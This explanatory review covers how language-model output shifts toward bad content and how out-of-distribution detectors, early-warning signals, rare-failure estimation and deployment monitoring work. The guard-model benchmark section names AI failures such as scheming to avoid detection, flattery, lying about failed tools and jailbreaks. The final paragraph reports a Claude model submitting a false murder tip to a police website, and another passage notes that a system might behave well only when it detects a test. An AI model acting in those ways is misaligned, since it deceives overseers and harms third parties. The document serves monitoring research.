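The main test of February 2026 used two versions each of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 million to 410 million weights. These models are very small by current standards. The prompts were the flat-Earth question, "Are vaccines dangerous?", "Is it fun to hurt people?" and, as a control, a prompt about the French capital. Excluding the control, there were 18 combinations of model and prompt.

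Johnson and Huo tested whether the formula correctly predicted an immediate or a delayed change to D. It was right in 16 of the 18 cases, or 15 of 16 excluding two close to the boundary. Always predicting an immediate change would have been right in 13.

Only five of the 18 cases involved a delayed change, the one kind for which the formula gives a number of steps. The formula classified three of those five correctly. The 13 immediate cases are weak evidence because the prediction and the observation in them are the same calculation. To make a prediction, the researchers let the model generate one token and compare the new state's dot products with B and D. If the dot product with D is larger, they predict an immediate change. They record the change as happening at the first token after which the dot product with D is larger, so for an immediate change the two always agree.

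In a separate check that depended less on the vectors, Claude, a language model from Anthropic, sorted 704 generated sentences into B and D. Human labels matched Claude's completely. In 16 of the 18 cases, Claude's labels matched the vectors on whether D content appeared. Both mismatches involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" have similar vectors because they contain nearly the same words.

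However, the rules for sorting sentences defined D much more broadly than the six phrases did, including any sentence that was incorrect, off-topic, harmful or degenerate. The models also always chose the likeliest token, which is the zero-temperature limit. Nakaishi and colleagues found that a Pythia model of nearly the same size falls into repetition at low temperatures. Some of the tipping in these tests may therefore be the familiar tendency of small models to repeat themselves or go off topic.

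In May 2026 Johnson and Huo added Pythia-12B, which brought the score to 19 of 21 cases with the same three questions. They acknowledge that the numbers of immediate and delayed cases are uneven and that the cases are not independent.

### Simulations of one transformer block

The May paper also includes simulations of a complete transformer block with ten attention heads, normalisation and the usual further processing. The researchers ran it 50 times with different random weights. The output changed from B to D within 12 steps in every run, and at step 5 in 40 of them, compared with step 4 for the simple head.

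The term "random weights" overstates how much the runs varied. The attention matrices were small random variations on one fixed arrangement that copies parts of the input, and all 50 runs started from the same A, B and D. The result shows that tipping still occurs under small disturbances and when standard components are added, but not that it would happen at a similar step in a block with trained weights, whose matrices can differ greatly from this arrangement.

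Individual components had larger effects than the final difference of one step. Adding only the skip connection brought the change forward to step 2, and adding normalisation then cancelled most of that effect. These opposing effects might not cancel as closely elsewhere.

### Predictions, independent tests and scope

Johnson and Huo say their formula successfully predicted one result in advance. They posted the formula in April 2025. In March 2026, researchers at Stanford released conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo then analysed 207,443 of the chatbots' turns. The larger the share of earlier content that was of type D, the more likely the next turn was to be D, with an odds ratio of 4.7. If the user's last message was D, the odds were 2.7 times higher. The length of the conversation made no clear difference.

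The main text of the April 2025 paper covers a change within a single response and does not state these three findings as predictions. One of them does follow from the formula, since bad content in the prompt makes $n^*$ smaller. Johnson and Huo derived the version for whole conversations in later work. Their analysis also used the Stanford team's labels instead of vectors from inside a model, so it tests whether bad content tends to lead to more bad content, but not whether dot products determine when the change happens. Some conversations may be prone to such content from the beginning because of the person or the subject, and in those an early share of D would predict later D under almost any theory.

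Johnson and Huo also compare their theory with reports of harmful answers from commercial chatbots. In one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts to be harmful. Johnson and Huo argue that patterns in these reports, such as rates of harmful answers that differ by topic, fit their formula. But they could not see the chatbots' internal vectors, and many other explanations would fit the same patterns.

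*PNAS Nexus* published a version of the theory in 2026. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes it as a minimal mechanism within a single effective attention head. No other group appears to have published a test of the formula on a trained model, or a detailed criticism of it. The Stanford conversations are independent data, but Johnson and Huo did the analysis. Johnson co-founded a company that advises on using AI, which the February paper discloses as a competing interest but describes as not directly related. A useful independent test would fix the phrases beforehand, choose many prompts for which the formula predicts a delay, and have people who had not seen the predictions decide when the output went wrong.

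This theory does not address OOD inputs or chemists' searches for transition states. All the test questions are about familiar topics, and the formula has no measure of how unusual a prompt is. An unfamiliar prompt might change $A \cdot B$ and $A \cdot D$, making the change happen earlier or later, but it might equally produce content that belongs to neither B nor D. Johnson and Huo call B and D "basins", but each is an average of six phrases, with no energy that the model minimises and no saddle point for a chemist's search to find. The boundary between B and D is the flat surface where $x = 0$. Johnson and Huo propose monitoring $x in real time to warn of approaching bad output, which would require someone to define bad output beforehand.

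## Signals that an input is unfamiliar or a change is near

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Unlike the monitor that Johnson and Huo propose, it doesn't require a description of bad output. The network's weights stay fixed, so each score describes a point in input space.

### Four ways to score an input

The simplest detector treats a low maximum softmax probability as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. For the X-ray with logits of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, that probability is 51%. The detector can miss unfamiliar inputs because networks can be almost certain about inputs far from their training data, as Hein's team found with random noise. It also loses information because softmax ignores the overall level of the logits.

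The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and $T$ is a constant, often 1. Two invented images show the difference:

| Logits | Highest probability | Energy score, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 3 | 99.95% | −12.0 |
| 2, −6, −7 | 99.95% | −2.0 |

The second image has lower logits for every class, so its energy is higher and the detector scores it as less familiar. This energy is a single number calculated from one input's logits. It shares only its name with the energy in the chemists' landscapes, since no system moves towards lower values of it.

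A detector can also measure how far an input is from the training data in the network's internal features, which are the signals in one of its hidden layers. If $h$ is the list of features for the new input, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training features and $\Sigma$, their covariance, describes how widely they spread and how they vary together. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are unrelated. An input that is 5 above average in the first feature has a distance of 5, while one that is 5 above average in the second has a distance of only 0.5. A nearest-neighbour detector skips the averages and measures the distance to the closest training examples. Neither method works if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar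 images the same features, which Pearce's team found to be the more common problem with ordinary images.

The fourth signal is disagreement among separately trained networks, which often agree on familiar inputs and diverge on new ones. If five networks put the probability of cancer at 90%, 88%, 91%, 89% and 92%, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points. If they put it at 95%, 20%, 70%, 45% and 90%, the standard deviation is 28 points. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one, and they may all agree on a wrong answer if they learned the same shortcut.

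### Obvious and subtle novelty in images

Researchers often compare detectors by setting each threshold so that 5% of familiar images raise a false alarm, then counting the unfamiliar images that the detector misses. They call the result FPR@95. Some benchmarks, including *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), use the same name for the false-alarm rate of a detector that catches 95% of anomalies, so figures from different benchmarks may not be comparable.

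Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an especially hard test from mistakes in ImageNet, whose photographs each carry one of 1,000 labels. They found 655 photographs that show something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish called a Denison barb with the label "electric ray". They then combined eight image classifiers with 21 detectors. These are the results for the most accurate classifier, with the best detector for each set of images:

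| Unfamiliar images | Missed, with 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, a set that people checked for familiar objects | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier set | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The last two sets have almost the same AUC, but the detector misses many more images in one than in the other. The AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how many images an alarm will miss at the one threshold it uses.

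These figures are optimistic in that the team chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, and different detectors did best on different sets. But the Fi-ImageNet-1k results may be too pessimistic for typical new objects, which would probably be easier to detect than images people had already mistaken for familiar objects. A better classifier did not solve the problem. The best combination of classifier and detector still missed 64.4%.

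Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images to text. With only the names of the 1,000 familiar classes, the best network missed 71.8% of the unfamiliar images. The team then had a language model generate about 19,600 names of similar things outside those classes, so that the network could match an image to one of them instead. This reduced the misses to 51.3%. Using the correct names of the unfamiliar objects reduced them to 6.0%. The network's features therefore contained enough information to separate most of these images from familiar ones, but using it required knowing which unfamiliar objects might appear.

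Novelty that is obvious to a person can still be hard for a detector to recognise. *CORE* (2026) reports that, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, the highest softmax probability separated those photographs from the similar CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUC of 0.787, but from handwritten digits with an AUC of only 0.680. The energy score did slightly better, at 0.792 and 0.731. *AOE* (2026) reports averages over several sets of images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the softmax score had an AUC of 0.880 on subtle novelty and 0.907 on obvious novelty, but for one trained on CIFAR-100, it did better on subtle novelty (0.803) than on obvious novelty (0.778).

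No single detector performs best everywhere. In *CORE*, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.663 on the CIFAR-100 network, well below the softmax score's 0.782. But newer versions of the same distance performed best on six of the eight ImageNet classifiers that Rozumnyi's team tested.

Results can be much worse outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector that had not learned from examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUC within 0.01 of 0.5, the level of random guessing. Detectors that had learned from such examples averaged only 0.54.

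### Unfamiliar behaviour in language models

For text, a common signal is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each token from the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that language models are effective OOD detectors even without extra training. Detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful behaviour has proved harder. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe conversations. They deliberately left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, then tested whether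 the guard models could recognise them. They also added perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that a guard model with nine billion weights caught, with a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
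| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The paper's overall averages of 39% and 46% include the familiar kinds. For the seven new kinds alone, the averages are 31% and 39%. The OOD scores clearly helped with four of the seven but made almost no difference for the other three.

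Some of the misses occur because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which 95 have probability 0.5 and five have probability 0.001. Its perplexity is 2.7. A response whose tokens all have probability 0.3 has a perplexity of 3.3, so a slightly odd style throughout raises the score more than five very surprising tokens do. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked well for flattery, which affects many words, and poorly for lies about tools, which may affect only a few.

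Disagreement between guard models did not help here. A group of five caught slightly fewer unsafe conversations than one, because their scores were highly correlated. More varied training data also helped with some kinds of failure. A guard model trained on six of the new kinds and tested on the seventh became much better at recognising scheming and hidden tool use, but for most kinds it did little better than the pooled alarms of guard models each trained on one new kind.

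The distance score also flagged harmless inputs that were merely unfamiliar. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%. Developers can therefore correct false alarms with little data once they know the cause, but each new kind of harmless input may cause more.

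### How many alarms are right?

When novel inputs are rare, nearly all of even a good detector's alarms can be false. If 100 of 100,000 inputs (0.1%) are novel, a detector that catches 95% of them raises 95 correct alarms. If it also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar inputs, it raises 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the familiar ones, the proportion of correct alarms is

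$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Novel inputs | Caught | Familiar inputs flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |

The second row uses the catch rate from Fi-ImageNet-1k. Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching the last few novel inputs, although a stricter threshold usually causes more misses.

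A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate means 5,400 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three flagged pictures in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% if the errors were independent. But neighbouring pictures look alike, so a detector that wrongly flags one will often flag the next few.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

The arithmetic counts an alarm as correct whenever the input is novel, even if the network handles it well. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that novelty is the wrong thing to detect. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass in the simulation. In many of the altered settings, the movements were very different from those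 in training, but the network still kept the pole up. It coped well with different masses and less well with stronger gravity.

A network can also fail on a familiar input. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs.

Lin and colleagues predict whether the whole system is about to break a safety rule. For a car, the rule might be to stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall. At each moment, a separate network uses the car's last five positions and speeds to predict the next five. The safety margin is the smallest predicted distance to a wall minus 0.3 metres. If the predicted distances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 metres, the margin is 0.15 metres.

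That prediction may overestimate the margin, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The monitor therefore records how much each past prediction overestimated it and uses those errors to set an allowance, $C_t$. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the car above would trigger an alarm.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the allowance as results come in. It starts with a target error rate $\delta$ of 10% and sets the allowance so that a share $1-\delta_t$ of past errors fall within it. After each step, it updates $\delta_t$:

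$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With the team's choice of $\gamma = 0.005$, each such miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which tends to increase the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when there are nine successes for every miss.

This guarantees a long-run success rate of 90% however the inputs change. Over $T$ steps, the average success rate is at least

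$$0.9 - \frac{21}{T}$$

which is 79.5% for 200 steps but only 6% for 25. The guarantee is also an average over time, so it permits several misses in a row at a sharp corner.

A larger allowance causes more false alarms, so the team added incremental learning. The monitor saves the situations it predicted badly and trains extra prediction networks on them. This adds weights to the monitor without changing those of the network driving the car.

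The team tested this in two simulations. In the first, a small model car drove through corridors using 21 laser distance readings, some of which the team removed or made noisy. In the second, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track met as many as five. The warning time is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, up to a maximum of five:

| Test and method | Violations caught | Correct alarms | Warning, in steps |
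|---|---|---|---|
| **Model car, five readings missing** | | | |
| Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| With allowance and extra training | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| **Model car, noisy readings** | | | |
| Prediction alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| With adaptive allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| With allowance and extra training | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| **Race car, five other vehicles** | | | |
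| Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| With adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| With allowance and extra training | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

An earlier method, which assumes that conditions change only by a limited amount, caught fewer violations than prediction alone in all three tests. The adaptive allowance helped a lot with noise and traffic, but with missing readings most of the improvement came from the extra training. That training used examples from the same altered conditions, so the result shows how well the monitor can do after training on a new situation, not when it first encounters one.

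The monitor also had error-free data on the map, the car's state and every obstacle. If a camera failed to detect a pedestrian in fog, the monitor would predict that a path through the pedestrian was safe. Lin's approach suits systems with a clear safety rule and reliable measurements, but OOD detectors are still useful for checking those measurements.

### Does a shift announce itself?

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the behaviour changes. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which tests detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning, some detectors separated normal and abnormal situations well but were slow to cross their alarm thresholds. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that, for dialogues and language-model agents, only a small fraction of turns were highly relevant to a failure, and these often came late.

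Physics offers some hope of a more general warning. Imagine a ball in a valley that receives small random kicks. If the valley gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return to the bottom after each kick, which physicists call critical slowing down. A simple model of the ball's position is

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + \text{noise}$$

where $a$ approaches 1 as the valley flattens. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026), which applies the idea to human conversations, derives the variance of such a system:

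$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The variance is 1.3 times that of the noise when $a$ is 0.5, 5.3 times when it is 0.9, and 50 times when it is 0.99. The autocorrelation, which measures how closely each position resembles the one before, also rises towards 1. Both can be visible before the valley disappears and the ball rolls away.

Slowing down may be weak or absent before other kinds of change. For example, *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) explains that a strong random kick can throw a system out of a valley that is still stable, and that conditions can change too quickly for a system to keep up.

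Researchers disagree about whether a system slows down before a first-order transition, which is a jump between separate states. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that it does not, but *Critical phenomena and noise-induced phase transitions in neuronal networks* (2013) found slowing down before a first-order transition in a model of brain cells. The two results are compatible if slowing down depends on when the system leaves its current state. One valley can become deeper than another while both keep their shape, so a system that jumps at that point does not slow down first. Slowing down does occur if the system stays until its own valley has flattened, as in the brain-cell model.

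Whether a warning appears also depends on what is measured. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) studied a model in which the moving object has momentum. The autocorrelation of the object's position rises as the tipping point approaches, but that of its velocity does not. A neural network has thousands of internal signals, so one could easily monitor a signal that gives no warning.

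Image classifiers pose a more basic problem because they process each image separately and have no state that could recover slowly from a disturbance. A classifier's output may still fluctuate more near a decision boundary. In the earlier fog example, random variations of 0.02 in the fog density $x$ change the probability of answer A by about 2 percentage points at $x = 0.8$ and 5 points at the boundary. The logit difference fluctuates by the same amount in both places, so the increase comes from the shape of the softmax curve and provides no information beyond the probability itself. A completely new object can also appear from one image to the next, with no gradual change to measure beforehand.

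Two studies have looked for warnings during training, when the weights change. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of two training steps matters. The method takes one step on each of two small batches, in both orders, and compares the resulting weights. A larger difference indicates that the slope of the loss changes more as the weights change. The difference rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 on a task with nested brackets. Only two of the 29 runs failed to grok, so these experiments provide little evidence about false alarms.

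The other study, *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), followed language models as they learned to solve problems. The variance in the length of their solutions peaked as accuracy jumped, so the peak gave no advance warning of the change.

No published study appears to test whether rising variance or autocorrelation precedes a fixed network's sudden shift on out-of-distribution inputs. The closest experiment tests other signals. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) examines three language models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they run out of space. It identifies the token at which each loop began and checks whether the signals triggered an alarm before that token.

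One signal was entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, averaged over recent tokens. Another came from a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal signals. The team trained the probes on responses in which they knew where the loops began. They set each threshold to flag about 5% of healthy responses, and used alarms at random times for comparison. Among the looping responses that triggered an alarm, these are the shares in which the first alarm came before the loop:

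| Model | Random alarms | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 25% | 11% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 12% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 8% | 26% |

The probe's median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop for Apertus and 137 tokens before it for Llama, but 108 tokens after the loop had begun for Mistral. Entropy gave fewer early alarms than chance because a model's predictions usually become more certain only after it has started repeating itself.

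These differences did not show up in AUC, the usual measure of a detector. Every probe had an AUC above 0.99 for telling looping responses from healthy ones, but so did a rule that flagged any response once it reached the length limit, which is too late to give a warning.

The probes may have relied partly on response length, because loops in Apertus and Llama typically began after a healthy response would have ended. The probes also gave less warning on kinds of prompt that were missing from their training data, where the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. They still detected almost every loop eventually.

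## Monitoring after release

Tests before release cover only a tiny share of the inputs that a widely used system will receive, and they rarely include the kinds that nobody anticipated. Late alarms matter more because these tests can miss serious failures.

### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a network with fixed weights passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

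$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is 0.003%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, the test results are consistent with up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but developers would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one a day.

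The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A set of 100,000 tests made by slightly rewording 1,000 questions may provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests, for which the bound is 0.3%. Novel inputs are a bigger problem, because more tests of the existing kinds would not reveal failures on them. If 1% of daily uses are of a kind missing from the tests, and the system fails on 10% of those, it fails 10,000 times a day, more than 30 times the bound.

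### Estimating failures too rare to find

Developers often look for rare failures by having a red team search for inputs that make a system behave badly. They then train the system until it handles those inputs well. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a system is safe. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than it did. An advanced system might also behave well only when an input looks like a test. The center therefore wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes one.

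In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with harmless events in small models. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of a transformer with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each input distribution. Each estimation method could run a model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the chosen token entirely.

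The most accurate methods used importance sampling. This draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$, in which the rare output is more common than in the real distribution $p$, and then corrects for the difference:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,r(x_i)$$

Here $r(x_i)$ is 1 if input $x_i$ produces the rare output and 0 otherwise. Suppose 2% of the altered inputs produce it, and each of these is 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. The estimate is then 0.02/10,000, or two in a million.

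Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the output, but Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't. One method records a model's final internal signals for many inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This makes about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones. These methods did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. The pairing method also assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

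Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, broke the rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method keeps the internal signals that come closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, then sets a stricter standard. If 10% of the signals pass at each of seven stages, the estimated probability is $0.1^7$, or one in 10 million.

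Which method did best depended on how they scored mistakes. Wu and Hilton had used the score

$$\frac{P}{\hat P} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat P} - 1$$

where $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. With scores that punish low estimates this heavily, the pairing method could win because it tends to overestimate. With roughly symmetrical scores, the new method won on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. An audit for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

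The Alignment Research Center's more ambitious aim is to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to measure the combined probability of $10^{-18}$. Measuring each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about three million inputs. This shortcut relies on the conditions being independent. If one unfamiliar kind of input triggered all three together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

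The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports results for simple ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. A calculation based on the weights sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling can measure, with an error below 30%. But the networks had random, untrained weights, and training creates patterns that the calculation does not track.

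Trained networks remain very hard to analyse this way. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the problem as challenging "even for tiny models". The center's *AlgZoo* says that merely matching the accuracy of random sampling on one trained network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough. Nobody can yet use this approach to certify a released system. Even a perfect method would need a description of the inputs the system will receive, as the $3/n$ bound does, because an exact failure rate for clear photographs may not hold for foggy ones.

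### A monitoring cycle

Developers and operators have to keep checking a system while people use it. Hodge and colleagues describe this checking as part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. Before release, developers should plan how they will respond to alarms, and they should keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system runs.

The cycle starts with a log, which for a breast-screening system might contain each image, its score, the threshold, the software version and the type of scanner. The log should eventually include the outcome, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, so early checks have to rely on inputs and outputs.

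The next step is to compare recent data with a reference period in which the system worked well. Suppose a clinic screens 500 women a week, and the system normally flags 6.5% of them, as Google's mammography system did in its earlier test. It should flag about 33 women a week, with a standard deviation of 5.5. At the 11.3% later seen at one London screening service, it would flag about 57, more than four standard deviations above the expected number. The clinic could notice this within a week, before anyone had a diagnosis. A rise to 7.5% would add only five women a week, so it would take about 5,500 women, or 11 weeks, to reach three standard deviations. Real rates also vary with the mix of women, so a practical alarm would need a wider margin.

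Comparing each month only with the previous one can miss drift, a gradual change in the inputs or the right answers. A rise of 0.2 percentage points a month would take the rate from 6.5% to 11.3% in two years, although each month would look much like the one before. Comparing every month with the same reference period avoids this problem.

Someone has to investigate the cause of an unusual count. Hodge and colleagues give examples of what might have changed. A camera mounting may have worn and begun to vibrate, or one piece of software may use Celsius while the rest uses Fahrenheit. An owner may have taken a car designed for American roads to Britain. A hospital robot may have started working with patients instead of staff. Rerunning stored inputs from the reference period can help narrow down the cause. If the outputs match the old ones, the inputs the system now receives have probably changed;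 otherwise, someone has probably changed the software or its settings.

Meanwhile, the system may need to fall back to a safer mode. Ferreira and colleagues describe switching to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect network. This is difficult for a car, because without its camera network it may be unable to recognise a pedestrian. Designers therefore often make the car hand control to a human driver or brake. A handover is dangerous if the driver has little time to react. In the Tesla crashes that American investigators reviewed, any warning came only just before impact. Emergency braking can also be dangerous on a motorway.

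Some problems have milder remedies. A backup sensor can replace a faulty camera, and software can remove haze from an image. Neither helps when the network has no class for an object. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a network could output "vehicle" when it cannot distinguish between "car" and "truck". A screening clinic has an easier fallback, since radiologists can read the images without the system.

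If the cause is a new kind of input, developers may retrain the network on logged examples. Companies commonly store large numbers of camera frames for people or other software to label later. Retraining can make a network worse at recognising inputs it was trained on earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Retraining also moves the network to a new point in weight space, perhaps to a different minimum, so the results of the old network's 100,000 clean tests may not hold for the new one. Repeating those tests can reveal lost abilities, but developers also need examples that nobody used to design the repair. If a team trains on 200 logged failures and then tests on the same 200, a perfect score may show only that the network has memorised them. Once the new version passes, the team releases it, chooses a new reference period and starts the cycle again.

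### Averages that hide a failure

Overall accuracy can look stable while a network fails badly on a small group of inputs. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time, and its accuracy then falls to 50% on a group that makes up 2% of inputs. Overall accuracy falls only to 94.1%.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on a group that makes up 2% of cases, and stays at 95% on the rest. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the number of correct answers would fall from 950 to 941, which could easily be chance. Among the 20 cases from the group, it would fall from 19 to 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. Operators can therefore find some failures sooner by tracking each type of scanner, kind of weather or group of patients separately.

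Monitoring groups of inputs separately has limits. If an operator tracks 200 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, the operator will get about ten false alarms a month. The operator also has to choose the right groups in advance, and a novel input may not belong to any of them.

### Evidence from deployed systems

In the London screening study, a simple count of flags revealed the shift after about two weeks. A silent trial like this gives operators some of the benefits of monitoring before patients face the risk.

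Much larger studies can miss brief failures. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists chose whether to use AI support for each examination. With AI support, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Because the radiologists made the choice, the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

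That is good evidence that the system helped on average, but not that it worked at every site in every month. The AI group included about 261,000 women. If they were spread evenly over the sites and the 20 months, each site would have found about seven cancers a month with AI support. If one site had missed all of them for a month, the overall rate would have fallen only from 6.70 to 6.67 per 1,000.

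*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an older case, an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. When the Covid-19 pandemic quickly changed the mix of patients, the alarm began to go off too often, and the hospital turned it off in April 2020. The alarm used a simpler statistical model than a neural network, but the hospital took the same steps. Staff noticed a change in the outputs, traced it to a change in the patients, and went back to working without the alarm.

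Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still fail in a specific situation. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the driverless-car company Waymo, estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Later that year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and the company issued a recall that December.

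Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, so crash statistics could not have revealed the fault. The five later incidents show why a repair must be tested too. The case has not been shown to be an out-of-distribution shift, since school buses are common in American cities and the cause may have been ordinary driving software rather than a neural network.

Detection can also be slow when a developer runs its own model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of them submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal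 evaluations. There is no evidence that an unfamiliar input caused the model to submit the false tip.

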